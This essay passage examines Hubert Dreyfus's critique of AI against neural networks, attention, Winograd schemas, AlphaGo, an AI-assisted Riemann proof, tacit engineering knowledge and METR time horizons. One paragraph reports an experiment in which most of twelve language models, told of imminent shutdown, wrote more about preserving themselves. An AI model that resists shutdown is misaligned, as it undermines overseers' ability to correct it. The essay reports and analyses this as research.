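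Dreyfus rejected both action-oriented representations and the extended mind. A system that holds many action-oriented representations still has to find the ones that are relevant now, so the frame problem comes back. Putting a belief in a notebook changes where it is, but thinking is still a matter of consulting beliefs, whereas Heidegger's point was that people absorbed in what they are doing consult nothing. Dreyfus called the extended mind "contrived, trivial, and irrelevant" in comparison. He also pointed out that Wheeler, who had made the frame problem the test of any new approach, ended his book without a solution and asked readers to give some credit to his "informed intuitions".

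Wheeler replied in *Cognition in Context* (2008) that Dreyfus's own proposal was incomplete until somebody explained how a physical system could be "always already" in a context. He split the frame problem in two. Acting sensibly *within* a context could come from many special-purpose links between sensing and acting, similar to those in Brooks's robots, and some of these links might well involve representations. Moving *between* an open-ended number of contexts required something else, and for this he proposed *continuous reciprocal causation*, in which the parts of a system influence one another so constantly that nobody can assign a separate job to each. He accepted that such a system could not be explained in terms of representations.

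That concedes a lot to Dreyfus and leaves a much smaller disagreement over whether representations play any part in familiar, smooth activity. Wheeler has the better case on this point. Dreyfus objected that giving representations any role at all had "so far proved to be a dead end", but Pengi's roles did what Agre and Chapman needed, and Pengi was limited because it did not learn. Neither Dreyfus nor Wheeler had much more than a name for the solution to moving between contexts, since mutual influence is easy to arrange and most ways of arranging it produce nothing intelligent.

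### A body like ours

At the end of his paper, Dreyfus raised a difficulty for his own side. In Freeman's model, things are significant to the rabbit because of its needs. For things to be significant to a machine as they are to people, it would need a model of "a body very much like ours", including our desires, pleasures, pains, ways of moving and cultural background. He thought nobody had a chance of building such a model.

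This could make his thesis impossible to test, because a defender can blame any failure on the machine's body not being enough like ours, and dismiss any success by saying that things still don't matter to the machine as they matter to us. He had made a bolder forecast in 1985, when he told Science 85 he would bet that the question would be settled within 20 years. His hunch was that people would no longer be trying. By 2005 the forecast was about half right, since symbolic AI had lost its dominance but AI researchers had moved on to programs that learn instead of giving up.

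Dreyfus's own claim can be tested, though. He wrote that a machine would need a detailed description of our body and motivations "so that it could learn to act intelligently in our world", and observers can check whether a machine acts intelligently. They could put a system with no such body into situations its builders had not prepared it for, change something that matters, and compare how often it and people notice. If it did as well as people, Dreyfus would be wrong, whatever the situation was like for the machine, if anything. The thesis becomes untestable only if his defenders respond to such a result by claiming that things don't matter to the machine.

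### What became of the programme

Brooks's approach had the most practical success. iRobot, a company he founded with two colleagues, released the Roomba vacuum cleaner in 2002. Early models cleaned without a map, switching between a few behaviours such as spiralling, following a wall and turning away from furniture. From 2015 the more expensive models built a map, which lets a robot avoid cleaning one patch repeatedly and missing another. A map helps because a robot on the floor can see only a little of the world at a time, even if the world is, as Brooks put it, its own best model. Chinese rivals whose machines also mapped rooms had overtaken iRobot by the time it filed for bankruptcy in December 2025.

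Pengi's influence was less direct. Agre noticed that people cited it often, and thought one reason was that the American military had become interested in autonomous battlefield robots that could cope with surprises. "Reactive planning" became an ordinary topic in AI, but without Heidegger's ideas. Agre left AI for the social sciences.

Philosophers have done most to continue the work on Freeman and Merleau-Ponty, and the result is mostly theory. In 2014, for example, Jelle Bruineberg and Erik Rietveld restated maximal grip in terms of Karl Friston's theory that living things act to reduce the mismatch between what they expect and what they sense. Engineers built the most impressive robots of 2025 and 2026, including Ace, by training neural networks, and did not set out to build an intentional arc. The essay *Building Heideggerian AI*, from Components, nevertheless calls neural networks and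 language models Heideggerian, on the grounds that they learn what a strawberry looks like from examples instead of rules. Dreyfus used the term in 2007 for a much more demanding project, in which a machine had to learn but also had to have needs that made some things matter to it more than others.

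## Whether systems that learn from examples escape the critique

In 1988, when neural networks were coming back into fashion, Dreyfus and his brother Stuart acknowledged that their case against hand-written rules did not apply to networks, which learn from examples. They still expected networks to disappoint, because they thought a learning machine must have needs like ours. Dreyfus repeated this argument in 2007.

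### Learning by adjusting numbers

A neural network is a formula, usually a large one, containing adjustable numbers called weights. The smallest possible network has one weight. Suppose it multiplies its input by that weight, the weight starts at 0.5, and the right output for an input of 2 is 3. The network outputs 1. The training procedure squares the difference to get an error of 4, then calculates how fast the error would change as the weight increased. This rate is −8, so raising the weight would reduce the error, and the procedure raises it by a small fraction of 8. If the fraction is a twentieth, the weight becomes 0.9 and the output 1.8. The next step takes the weight to 1.14 and the output to 2.28, and later steps bring the output as close to 3 as needed.

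Useful networks have millions or billions of weights, arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies each output of the layer before by a separate weight, adds up the results, and passes on the total after a simple adjustment, such as replacing negative totals with zero. A method called *backpropagation* calculates the same kind of slope for every weight, starting from the error at the output and working back layer by layer.

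*What Computers Still Can't Do* (Dreyfus, 1992) describes a network called NETtalk that learned to read English aloud. It took in seven characters of text at a time and was trained to pronounce the middle one. It started with random weights and produced noise, but after many hours of training, native speakers could easily understand it. Its designers wrote a rule for adjusting the weights but no rule for pronouncing the letter *c*.

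Frank Rosenblatt had built simple networks in the late 1950s. In 1969 Minsky and Papert proved that a network with no layers between input and output cannot do some easy tasks, such as telling whether an odd number of points are lit, without an impractically large number of units. The proof did not cover networks with more layers, but Minsky and Papert added their "intuitive judgment" that extra layers would not help. Papert had accused Dreyfus of taking the failure of one method as proof that no method exists, and he came close to making the same mistake with this judgment. According to Dreyfus and Dreyfus, in *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain*, nearly everyone in AI then gave up on networks.

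### How a language model weighs words

Language models learn by predicting the next word in very large amounts of text. Since 2017, most have used an operation called *attention*, which lets the other words in a passage change what the model computes for each word.

A language model processing the phrase "the river bank" starts by replacing each word with a list of numbers. The list for "bank" is the same wherever the word occurs, so at first it fits rivers and money equally well. The model then uses weights learned in training to calculate three more lists from each word's list: a *query*, a *key* and a *value*. To find how much each word should affect "bank", it multiplies the query for "bank" by that word's key, entry by entry, and adds up the products.

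| Word | Key | Score | Score ÷ 2 | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | (0, 1, 0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | (0, 0) |
| river | (2, 0, 0, 0) | 4 | 2 | 0.67 | (4, 0) |
| bank | (0, 1, 2, 0) | 2 | 1 | 0.24 | (2, 2) |

The model divides each score by 2, the square root of the key's length, to keep the scores from growing too large. It then raises *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each result, which gives 1, 7.39 and 2.72, and divides each by their total so that the weights add up to 1. Finally, it multiplies each value by its weight and adds the results. If the first entry of a value stands for water and the second for money, "bank" has gone from (2, 2) to about (3.2, 0.5). If the phrase were "the savings bank", and "savings" had the same key as "river" but the value (0, 4), the result would be about (0.5, 3.2).

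These numbers are invented, and the entries in a real model don't have such clear meanings. Real lists have hundreds or thousands of entries, and many sets of queries, keys and values work in parallel, each responding to different relations between words. The model repeats the whole operation through dozens of layers.

### The difficulties of 1965

Attention deals well with the circle of definitions that Dreyfus described in 1965, because a language model does not have to settle the meaning of any one word first. Each word starts with a provisional list of numbers, and each layer revises all the lists together using the rest of the text (or, in most models that write text, the words so far). Papert's schoolchild solves two equations at once in much the same way.

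Dreyfus argued that a planning program needs a higher program to decide what is essential, and that this leads to an endless series of programs. A language model calculates a word's relevance by multiplying two lists of numbers, which depend on the model's weights. Training adjusts those weights according to errors in predicting text, so no higher program has to choose them and the regress stops.

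Learning from examples only partly deals with the endless list of facts. Nobody has to program in the fact that horses can have allergies, since people have mentioned it often enough for a model to pick it up. But a model's attention mechanism can't weigh the goldenrod growing by the track if none of the text or pictures the model receives show it, whereas a bettor at the rail may happen to see it.

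Attention doesn't much resemble the human ability that Dreyfus called zeroing in, because it counts everything out. A model that writes text compares each word with every word before it, which takes about 50 million comparisons for a 10,000-word passage in each attention head of each layer. Dreyfus was right that nobody could do this for all the facts in the world, but a computer can easily do it for the words on a few dozen pages.

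### What counts as the same

In 1988 Dreyfus and Dreyfus thought neural networks might show that Heidegger was right that people behave intelligently in the world without a theory of it. They also argued that the units inside a trained network do not stand for stable features of its subject matter, because one more correction would change what the units respond to. In 1992 Dreyfus withdrew this argument in a note, admitting that a network that had found the right features would need no more correction. He relied instead on studies of NETtalk that found no consistent features across networks trained from different random starting weights.

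Later evidence is less favourable to Dreyfus. In 2020 Chris Olah and colleagues found that four image-recognition networks of different designs all contained units that respond to curves. So networks can converge on some of the same features, though this falls well short of a written theory of how to see.

The brothers' main objection concerned generalisation. A network has to treat new cases as people would, but any set of examples can be extended to new cases in many ways. Dreyfus told the story of an army network that learned to pick out photographs of a forest with tanks in it, then failed on new photographs. The pictures with tanks had been taken on a sunny day and the others on a cloudy day, and the network had learned to detect shadows. The story is probably a legend, since the writer Gwern Branwen looked for the original experiment and could not find it, but the problem is real. In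 2018 researchers found that a network trained to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays could identify which hospital an image came from, and often did worse on images from hospitals it had not been trained on.

The network that learned to detect shadows instead of tanks was wrong only by our standards, since one could equally say that it had generalised correctly to a different type. Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus said that designers can restrict a network to the generalisations they want, but that the intelligence is then the designers' and won't carry over to new contexts. They concluded that a network that learned for itself would have to share our "needs, desires, and emotions" and have a humanlike body that could be injured.

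By 1992 Dreyfus was also considering reinforcement learning. He was impressed by a backgammon program that had reached the level of a good tournament player by playing hundreds of thousands of games against itself, but he thought the relevance problem came back. A baseball manager brings on a substitute batter who has a lower average than the man he replaces, a higher average in day games, and a lower one against left-handed pitchers. The manager can't work out from more statistics which of these matters today. A machine could keep records of how much each feature mattered, but features matter in combination, and 100 features already make 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples. Dreyfus thought that the brain, with hundreds of trillions of adjustable connections, could store enough of this information, and that no foreseeable computer could.

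He was wrong about the scale required. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, wrote fluent prose with 175 billion weights, roughly a thousandth of his figure for the brain. He had assumed that a machine must collect separate statistics for each combination, but a network uses the same weights in many situations, so what it learns from "river bank" also affects how it handles "river bed".

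Dreyfus's argument about needs and bodies shows that a network must have a standard of sameness that matches ours, but not that this standard must come from the network's own needs. People's needs affect what they write, including which things they group together and which differences they mention. A model that learns to predict their writing learns many of these groupings. Developers then train it further on people's ratings of its answers, which brings it closer to what people find appropriate.

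### Pronouns

In 1992 Dreyfus also discussed Cyc, Douglas Lenat's project to write down common sense by hand as millions of facts and rules. Lenat collected sentences that show how much readers supply for themselves. In "Mary saw a dog in the window. She wanted it", "it" means the dog. If the second sentence is "She smashed it" or "She pressed her nose up against it", "it" means the window. Dreyfus thought readers understand this by imagining how they would feel and by knowing from experience how to get closer to something behind a barrier. He expected Cyc to fail because it had neither ability, and Cyc never acquired general common sense.

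Winograd had published a similar example in 1972. In "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence," "they" refers to the councilmen, but if "feared" is changed to "advocated," it refers to the demonstrators. In 2011 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a test made of such pairs, which he named Winograd schemas. He offered it as an alternative to Turing's test, in which a machine can do well by being evasive. The questions had to be easy for people, and counting which words usually occur together was not supposed to help. A sentence in which a racing car overtakes a school bus because "it" was going so fast fails the second condition, since "fast" often occurs with "racing car."

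WinoGrande followed in 2019 with about 44,000 problems of this type, after filtering removed many that could be solved from word associations.

| System | Year | Original schemas | WinoGrande |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best entrant in the first contest (60 similar questions) | 2016 | 58% | – |
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 71% | – |
| RoBERTa, after extra training on WinoGrande | 2019 | 90% | 79% |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | – | 87.5% |
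| People | – | about 92% | 94% |

Guessing would score about 50 per cent. The original schemas had been online for years, so some models had probably met them in training, but WinoGrande makes it hard to explain the whole improvement that way. Levesque had hoped that passing the test would require thinking. In 2022 a group including two people who had helped him develop it declared it defeated and concluded that it had not measured common sense very well.

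That verdict came after the machines passed the test, which is a reason to doubt it. The simplest conclusion is that a reader can choose the right noun without imagining wanting a dog. Dreyfus may still have been right about how people do it.

### The four areas in late 2026

The two areas that Dreyfus called programmable in 1965 have turned out to be so. In 2007, for instance, a team led by Jonathan Schaeffer proved that draughts is a draw if both sides play perfectly. The other two areas are the real test of his critique, and they include go, translation, riddles, ill-defined problems and mathematical proof.

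Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players, by four games to one in 2016. One network suggested promising moves, another judged positions, and a search program looked ahead. AlphaGo therefore did the zeroing in, which Dreyfus had wanted to leave to a person, as well as the counting out. A year later, AlphaGo Zero, which learned without any human games, won 100 games to none against the version that had played Lee. But these programs do not evaluate positions as people do. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, an American amateur, won 14 of 15 games against a program stronger than any professional. He slowly surrounded a group of its stones that itself formed a ring, and the program didn't detect the danger, which a human player would have noticed. The Dreyfus brothers' point that a network may not generalise as people do holds here, for a network that learned mainly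 by playing against itself.

Dreyfus put translation among the problems that digital computers could not handle at all. Current language models normally translate "pen" in Bar-Hillel's example, "The box was in the pen", as a playpen. Quality drops for languages with little written text, and publishers still want human translators for literature, but these are differences of degree.

Models answer familiar riddles easily, which shows little because the answers are in their training text. Altered riddles are a better test. In one well-known riddle, a boy's father dies in a crash and the surgeon says "I can't operate on him, he's my son"; the surgeon is the boy's mother. In 2024 some models still answered that the surgeon was his mother when the riddle stated that the surgeon was his father. Models that write out their reasoning before answering make this kind of mistake less often. People also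 misread altered riddles, but seldom when the riddle states the answer.

**Ill-defined problems.** These are the hardest to judge because nobody can say in advance what would count as a solution. Calling them "totally intractable" was wrong, since language models now give usable results for requests as vague as "make this speech less dull". The model either follows a likely interpretation or responds with a clarifying question. The speaker still has to decide whether the speech is better, and may find out what she wanted only when she reads the new draft.

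Dreyfus thought computers could make only slight progress on proofs that no general procedure can find. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis "working with Claude", the company's language model (Yates, 2026, *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*). The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, sets a very tight limit on how far the number of primes up to a given point can stray from a simple estimate. Alpöge published the proof as code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check that each step follows from the ones before. According to Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, it is 17 million lines long, probably more than people had ever written in Lean. Independent mathematicians ran it through several checking programs and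 confirmed the next day that every step was valid.

*AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports that Alpöge guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and that he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Alpöge and Claude therefore shared the zeroing in. The checking was pure rule-following, which symbolic AI always did well. This is quite close to the partnership between person and machine that Dreyfus proposed, except that he did not expect the machine to contribute good ideas.

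### Deposits of know-how

Martin and Williams explain the success of language models by extending their account of Deep Blue's stored games, which they call a "material sedimentation" of human intelligence. Each game records what one player did on one occasion, but it builds on ideas that people tried out in millions of unrecorded games. They think Deep Blue's use of these games was an early example of a large language model, written in chess notation. ChatGPT draws in the same way on what people have written. Martin and Williams prefer to treat it not as an intelligent machine but as one component of an "extended-mind cyborg", in which people write the training text, choose what goes into it and compose the requests.

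Noller (2025) holds a similar view in *4E cognition and the coevolution of human–AI interaction*. He calls language models "linguistic enactors" that have no body but take part in human activities through dialogue, drawing on purposes and biases that people have left in their texts.

This is the best short explanation of why a system without needs can generalise as we do. It also predicts, apparently correctly, that models should be weakest where people leave few written records, as in much manual work. But it fails as a general account of learning machines, because AlphaGo Zero learned without human games and played better than the version trained on them.

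The Riemann proof is a harder case because, although Claude had learned its mathematics from people, the deposits contained no proof of the hypothesis, since nobody had one. Mathematicians also build on what others have written, so if drawing on deposits means Claude contributed nothing itself, the same is true of them. Martin and Williams reported in 2025 that deductive logic did not seem to be ChatGPT's strongest suit. That observation has dated quickly, but their claim that people and models can do together what neither can do alone fits Alpöge's account rather well.

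### Relevance without anything mattering

Shakeri (2026), in *The Metaphysics We Train*, concedes more to the engineers than Dreyfus did. He accepts that attention picks out what is relevant without an endless regress of rules, and that language models work. But he objects that attention reduces relevance to arithmetic. The weights must add up to 1, so a model can give one word more weight only by giving others less, and it has to put everything on a single scale. He thinks models lack what Heidegger called *care*, the concern with one's own life that makes some things matter. In his view a model can be 60 per cent confident of one reading and 40 per cent of another, but it can't recognize that a situation requires commitment instead of a probability.

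Shakeri thinks this explains some failures that technical accounts only describe. For example, a program that allocates medical care to save money may succeed by denying treatment to expensive patients. Engineers would say somebody chose the wrong objective. Shakeri adds that the program could not question whether it should be optimising at all, because nothing was at stake for it.

The explanation works for a simple allocation program, which has no way to represent the objection, but it works less well for a language model. A current model asked to design such a scheme will often point out that it would harm the sickest patients, because people have written that many times. Shakeri could answer that the model only repeats their concern. That may be true, but then the absence of care no longer predicts what the system will do, and the claim is now about what the system is. He also concedes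 that human bureaucracies often optimise just as blindly, and says only that their members can in principle feel uneasy about it.

One of Shakeri's claims is easier to test. Image generators used to produce trousers with three legs. Shakeri says this happened because they have no world in which trousers are for wearing, and that more data or larger networks could not fix it, even in principle. Such errors were notorious in 2022 and 2023 but have since become much rarer, although the programs were not given bodies.

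Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate*, trace hallucinations, fluent statements that are untrue or have no basis, to the same absence. They argue that attention relates words only to other words, in a "flat" space with no lived time, mood or care to rule anything out. For example, someone asks how Aristotle's lessons from Galileo affected his philosophy, and the model explains how, although Aristotle died nearly 1,900 years before Galileo was born. Because a language model always produces another word, they say, it has no way to withhold an answer.

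Ackermann and Emanuilov predict particular kinds of error, such as scrambled dates, broken moods and absurd uses of objects, and give seven examples from GPT-4. In one, a man who has forgotten his umbrella reaches for sunscreen because heavy rain is forecast. In another, a woman sits alone in the dark listening to the rain and wonders whether she has paid the gas bill. The first is a real mistake, but the second is something people do. The examples cannot show that errors cluster as predicted, because there is only one answer to each prompt and no comparison with people. Ackermann and Emanuilov suggest a benchmark for each kind of error but report no results.

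They also ran an experiment on twelve models, telling each that it was about to be shut down. When a fictional history of reasoning came before this message, ten of the twelve wrote more about preserving themselves. Reminding the models that they had no self or goals reduced this in most of them. The result shows that models continue the kind of text they are given, but it doesn't connect false statements with a lack of care.

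The central step in Ackermann and Emanuilov's argument is mistaken. A model must always produce a next word, but it can produce "I don't know" and then the marker that ends the answer. Their own recommendation, training that rewards withholding an answer, would be pointless if the design made that impossible. A more convincing explanation, from a 2025 OpenAI paper, is that most tests give no credit for admitting ignorance, so training favours guessing, as multiple-choice exams do for students. Ackermann and Emanuilov concede that newer models usually avoid the Galileo mistake, but attribute this to added checks that mask the underlying flaw. If they count errors as evidence for the theory and explain successes this way, no result could count against it.

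### Skills that no rules capture

Dreyfus argued that experts' skill goes beyond any rules they could state, and that computers would therefore never have it. Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, keeps the premise and reverses the conclusion. Systems that don't depend on stated rules can have the skill, and that is why they are valuable. Cheng offers this as a proof:

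1. Suppose that a set of rules people can read describes everything a language model does.
2. Such a set of rules would be an expert system.
3. Expert systems are much weaker than language models.
4. So no such set of rules exists, and the abilities that make language models better are the ones no readable rules capture.

The third step is true only of the expert systems that people have built. A set of rules that described everything a language model does would, by definition, do everything the model does. The history of expert systems shows that people could not write such rules, but it doesn't show that none exist. In a sense such rules already exist, since a computer runs a language model by following explicit instructions on a very long list of numbers, but nobody has a version short enough to understand.

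Cheng anticipates part of this and denies that length is the problem. His example is Cook Ding, who in the *Zhuangzi* carves oxen so well that his knife never needs sharpening. The best angle for the cook's wrist depends on the gap between the bones, which depends on how deep the knife has gone, which depends on how hard he pushed. Cheng thinks separate if-then rules can't, in principle, capture quantities that vary continuously and affect one another. But physicists routinely write equations for such systems, including Polanyi's cyclist, and computers solve them in small discrete steps to whatever accuracy is needed. Cheng is right that nobody could teach carving by handing over the equations.

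Cheng does not distinguish what rules can express from what people can understand, but the Riemann proof shows that something can be fully written down as rules and still explain nothing to anyone. It consists entirely of explicit steps that obey explicit rules, yet nobody can read it. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, reports that Alpöge's attempt at a version for people passed 250,000 pages, and that he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". Cheng's thesis is therefore safer as a claim about what people can understand than as one about what rules can express.

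### Madeleine

Lenat answered Dreyfus's argument about the body by pointing to Madeleine, a patient of the neurologist Oliver Sacks. She had been blind from birth and could not use her hands to read braille, so she had learned about the world from books that people read to her. Sacks found her highly intelligent and articulate. Lenat argued that if she could acquire common sense through language alone, perhaps a computer could too. Dreyfus replied in 1992 that Madeleine, unlike a computer, had feelings, a body with an inside and an outside, and long experience of dealing with people. He suggested that her bodily skills and imagination might be necessary for learning common sense "even from books".

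The British sociologist Harry Collins extended the argument based on Madeleine's case. *The Body-Related Controversy in Embodied Cognition* (Guo, 2026) traces the dispute. Collins did not share Lenat's optimism about AI, but he thought people become fluent by taking part in a community's talk, which requires little more of the body than something like ears, a larynx and the parts of the brain that handle language. On his view, a lion that learned to speak could pass as a person in conversation.

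Collins based this on a distinction between two kinds of expertise. *Contributory expertise* is the ability to carry out a practice, and *interactional expertise* is the ability to talk about it as well as its practitioners do. In his experiments, colour-blind people discussed colour so well that others could not tell them from people with normal sight. Collins had also spent decades among physicists who study gravitational waves, without doing any of their research. In 2006 he and one of the physicists answered the same set of questions, and nine other specialists tried to tell them apart. Seven couldn't decide, and the other two thought Collins was the physicist.

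Guo reports a strong objection to these experiments. Everyone who took part was already an adult with a lifetime of bodily experience, and may have used it to make sense of the new vocabulary. Collins, for example, already knew what it was like to be shaken or to wait for a faint sound. A fair test would require raising a child from birth with no sensation except speech, which would be wrong. Collins had a good reply, that Dreyfus kept changing what he meant by a body. Dreyfus meant flesh and blood when he discussed computers, but he needed a much more minimal notion to include what Madeleine had.

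Models trained only on text come close to the forbidden experiment. They have no ears or larynx, are never carried from room to room, and never feel hunger. Guo sees them as interactional expertise on a huge scale, and the evidence largely supports this. In 2023 Raja Marjieh and colleagues asked language models to rate how similar two colours or two sounds were. The answers correlated with people's, and those from GPT-4 reproduced the colour wheel. Dreyfus had held that a machine without a body like ours could not pass Turing's test. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had people chat for five minutes with a person and a program at once, then say which was the person. When the program was GPT-4.5, instructed to play a particular character, they chose it 73 per cent of the time.

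Five minutes is short, and Collins had warned that people in such conversations supply much of the sense they find in a machine's output. When a calculator displays 0.9999999, for example, its user reads it as 1 without thinking. But Jones and Bergen also tested ELIZA, a 1960s program whose users supplied nearly all the sense themselves, and people chose it as the human only 23 per cent of the time. Generous reading can't explain the difference between ELIZA's result and the language model's.

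A speaker can therefore be fluent in the language of a practice without a body, which counts heavily against Dreyfus. Collins was closer to the truth, but he thought a speaker needed at least ears and a larynx and had to learn by joining a community's conversation. Language models have no ears or larynx, and they learned from the community's records instead. The community still had to have bodies, since somebody had to see colours before there was any talk of colour for them to learn from.

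Collins's distinction also applies differently to machines than to people. A model that discusses cycling fluently still cannot ride a bicycle, just as Collins could not build a gravitational-wave detector. But in mathematics and programming, practitioners contribute in writing, so a system that produces only text can contribute too, as Claude did to the Riemann proof.

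## What hands-on engineering involves and how much of it AI can now do

In mathematics and programming, a person's whole contribution can be text. Most engineers contribute to something physical that has to work, and the drawings, manuals and reports they produce leave a lot out. Collins became known for studying physicists who tried and failed to build a laser from such reports.

### Copying a laser

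The TEA laser fires pulses of infrared light from carbon dioxide gas at atmospheric pressure. A Canadian defence laboratory announced it in 1970, and about half a dozen British laboratories set out to build their own. Collins interviewed the people there and reported in 1974 that nobody had built one using only published sources. Every team that succeeded had been in touch with someone who already had a working laser, and some teams with such contact still failed.

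If the wire from a large capacitor to the laser's upper electrode was much longer than eight inches, the gas sparked instead of glowing evenly. Early builders didn't know this, but those who copied the layout of a working laser got a short wire anyway, and could pass on the design without knowing that the wire's length mattered.

Anyone can write down that the wire must be short. Collins later classed such facts as tacit knowledge that people could state but happen not to. The physicists ran into the relevance problem when they wrote reports for other physicists. They left out the wire's length because they had no reason to pick it from hundreds of other facts about the apparatus.

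A later case of his involves a skill that is harder to put on paper. Physicists in Moscow had measured how long a sapphire crystal rings after a tap, and for about 20 years Western laboratories couldn't match the result. A Glasgow team matched it in 1999, after working alongside one of the Russians. The crystal hangs from a thread that needs a trace of grease, which the Russian sometimes applied by drawing the thread across the bridge of his nose. That method is easy to describe, but the Glasgow physicists still had to learn by trial how much grease was enough.

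### Turning feel into numbers

Engineers sometimes succeed in writing down what skilled people feel. Walter Vincenti, an aeronautical engineer who turned to history, gives an example in *What Engineers Know and How They Know It* (1990). In 1918 American pilots could tell a good aeroplane from a bad one but couldn't tell designers what to change. Over the next 25 years, engineers fitted aircraft with instruments that recorded how far and how hard the pilot moved the controls, and test pilots learned to fly set manoeuvres and describe them consistently. By 1943 the engineers had a list of requirements. One limited *stick force per g*, the extra pull on the control stick that a pilot needs for each additional g of acceleration, to at most six pounds for a fighter and fifty for a heavy bomber.

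This counts against the idea that nobody can express skilled feel in explicit terms. But the pilots were essential, because only they could say which of the many recorded quantities matched what they felt. And although designers can use the numbers as targets, nobody learns to fly from them.

Eugene Ferguson, another engineer turned historian, worried more about what engineers lose when they rely on numbers. In *Engineering and the Mind's Eye* (1992) he argued that engineers design largely by picturing things, and that they think with sketches, including those two people draw together as they talk. He thought engineering schools were wrong to replace drawing and workshop practice with analysis after the Second World War. One of his examples was a high-speed train whose fans sucked snow into the electrical equipment. The calculations may all have been right, but nobody had pictured the train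 in a snowstorm. Ferguson collected examples of failures and did not compare engineers trained in different ways, so his diagnosis of the schools is plausible but not established.

Julian Orr, an anthropologist at Xerox, accompanied photocopier repair technicians on their jobs and described their work in *Talking about Machines* (1996). Their manuals were decision trees in which the result of each test determined which page to turn to next. In one case the machine displayed an error code that pointed to the wrong part, and following the manual did not reveal the fault. The technician and a specialist kept testing the machine and swapping stories about earlier faults, about a dozen in all, until they worked out the cause.

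John Seely Brown, who ran the research centre where Orr worked, told a story about asking another technician how to trace a fault that spoiled only the occasional copy. The official procedure was to run off copies, perhaps a thousand, until the fault showed. The technician instead looked in the waste-paper bin beside the machine, which no photocopier diagram includes, because people keep their good copies and throw away the bad ones.

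Daniel Bobrow, who had once designed a language for representing knowledge with Winograd, was among the Xerox researchers who built an expert system to diagnose part of a copier. Technicians found it impressive but not very useful, because it covered faults they could already find. They wanted one another's stories. So in the 1990s Xerox built Eureka, a database of tips that technicians wrote and other technicians checked, and it spread through the company's repair force. Technicians could write down much of their know-how once they chose what was worth writing.

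### A vibrating pump

A hypothetical repair shows where different kinds of knowledge are used. A pump circulates cooling water in a factory, and its shaft turns 1,480 times a minute, or 24.7 times a second. A technician walking past notices that its hum has changed. She lays a hand on the casing, then attaches a sensor, which shows the strongest vibration at 49 cycles a second. That is about twice the shaft's speed, which often means that the pump and motor shafts are misaligned.

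If she only realigned them, the fault would soon return. Instead she follows the pipe along the wall and finds two bolt holes in a patch of fresh paint. Painters took down a pipe support last week and never put it back, so the weight of the pipe has pulled the pump's casing out of line.

The support has gone and the brick behind it is crumbling, so she needs a new bracket. The unsupported pipe is four metres long, with a bore of about 150 mm. Each metre weighs about 47 kg, 28 of steel and 19 of water, so the total is 188 kg, and the bracket will carry roughly half of that, or 94 kg. It must also have the right stiffness. A loaded bracket behaves like a spring, and one that sags by δ metres under its load naturally vibrates at about (1/2π)√(9.81/δ) cycles a second. A sag of 0.4 mm gives 24.9 cycles a second, almost exactly the speed of the pump, so even a bracket of ample strength could shake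 itself loose. A sag of 0.1 mm gives 49.8, nearly twice the pump's speed, which is no better. A sag of 0.2 mm gives 35, safely between the two.

The engineer draws the bracket, has it made, takes the weight off the pump with a hoist, bolts the bracket to sound brick, and realigns the shafts to within about a tenth of a millimetre. Tightening the last bolts moves the shafts, so she realigns them. Then she runs the pump, measures the vibration, and signs off the job.

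| Step | In this repair | Critique that predicts trouble for a machine |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Hearing a changed hum among all the other noises of the building | Relevance, body |
| Diagnosing | Connecting the vibration with painted-over bolt holes | Relevance, expertise |
| Calculating | The load on the bracket and the rate at which it vibrates | None, once somebody has chosen what to calculate |
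| Drawing | A bracket that avoids bad brick and leaves room for a spanner | Expertise, relevance |
| Fitting | Lifting, bolting and aligning by feel and by gauge | Body |
| Testing | Choosing when, and at what flow, to measure again | Relevance |
| Answering for the result | Signing that the pump is safe to run | Commitment |

The missing support is like the goldenrod at the racetrack, because knowing about pumps wouldn't lead anyone to consider the painters, and the maintenance log probably doesn't mention them.

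### Work done on a screen

The best evidence about AI concerns the steps that people do at a computer. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, times skilled people on a large set of tasks, fits a curve to a model's chance of success as the tasks get longer, and finds the length at which the model succeeds half the time. This *time horizon* was about an hour in March 2025. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's original chart showed it doubling every four months, and an update in November 2026 added much longer and more open-ended tasks. In that update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that the abilities models need for AI research are still growing fast and are getting harder to measure.

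The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than the individual figures. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, redid METR's analysis without assuming that human completion times were exactly known. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation, but an error as large as the typical difference between two people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A 10-hour horizon could then be anywhere from about 4 to 23 hours. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI, so going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The growth since early 2025 has been above 30 minutes, which makes it more impressive, if anything.

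The measure leaves out much of what the technician knows, though. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the tasks are mainly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and that a two-hour task is one a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours, while someone who already knew the project might be much quicker. In Winograd and Flores's terms, METR compares models with people who lack most of the local background. That is a reasonable way to compare abilities, but it removes the advantage of a technician who has worked around the same pump for ten years.

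Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, thinks AI does far better on tests than in ordinary work. At a success rate of 80 per cent, the time horizons he extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 times as long as the one OpenAI reports for AI in its own research, and 41 times as long as Google's. The ratios depend on converting one kind of score into another, so the exact numbers deserve little weight, but Dreyfus would have expected a gap in this direction.

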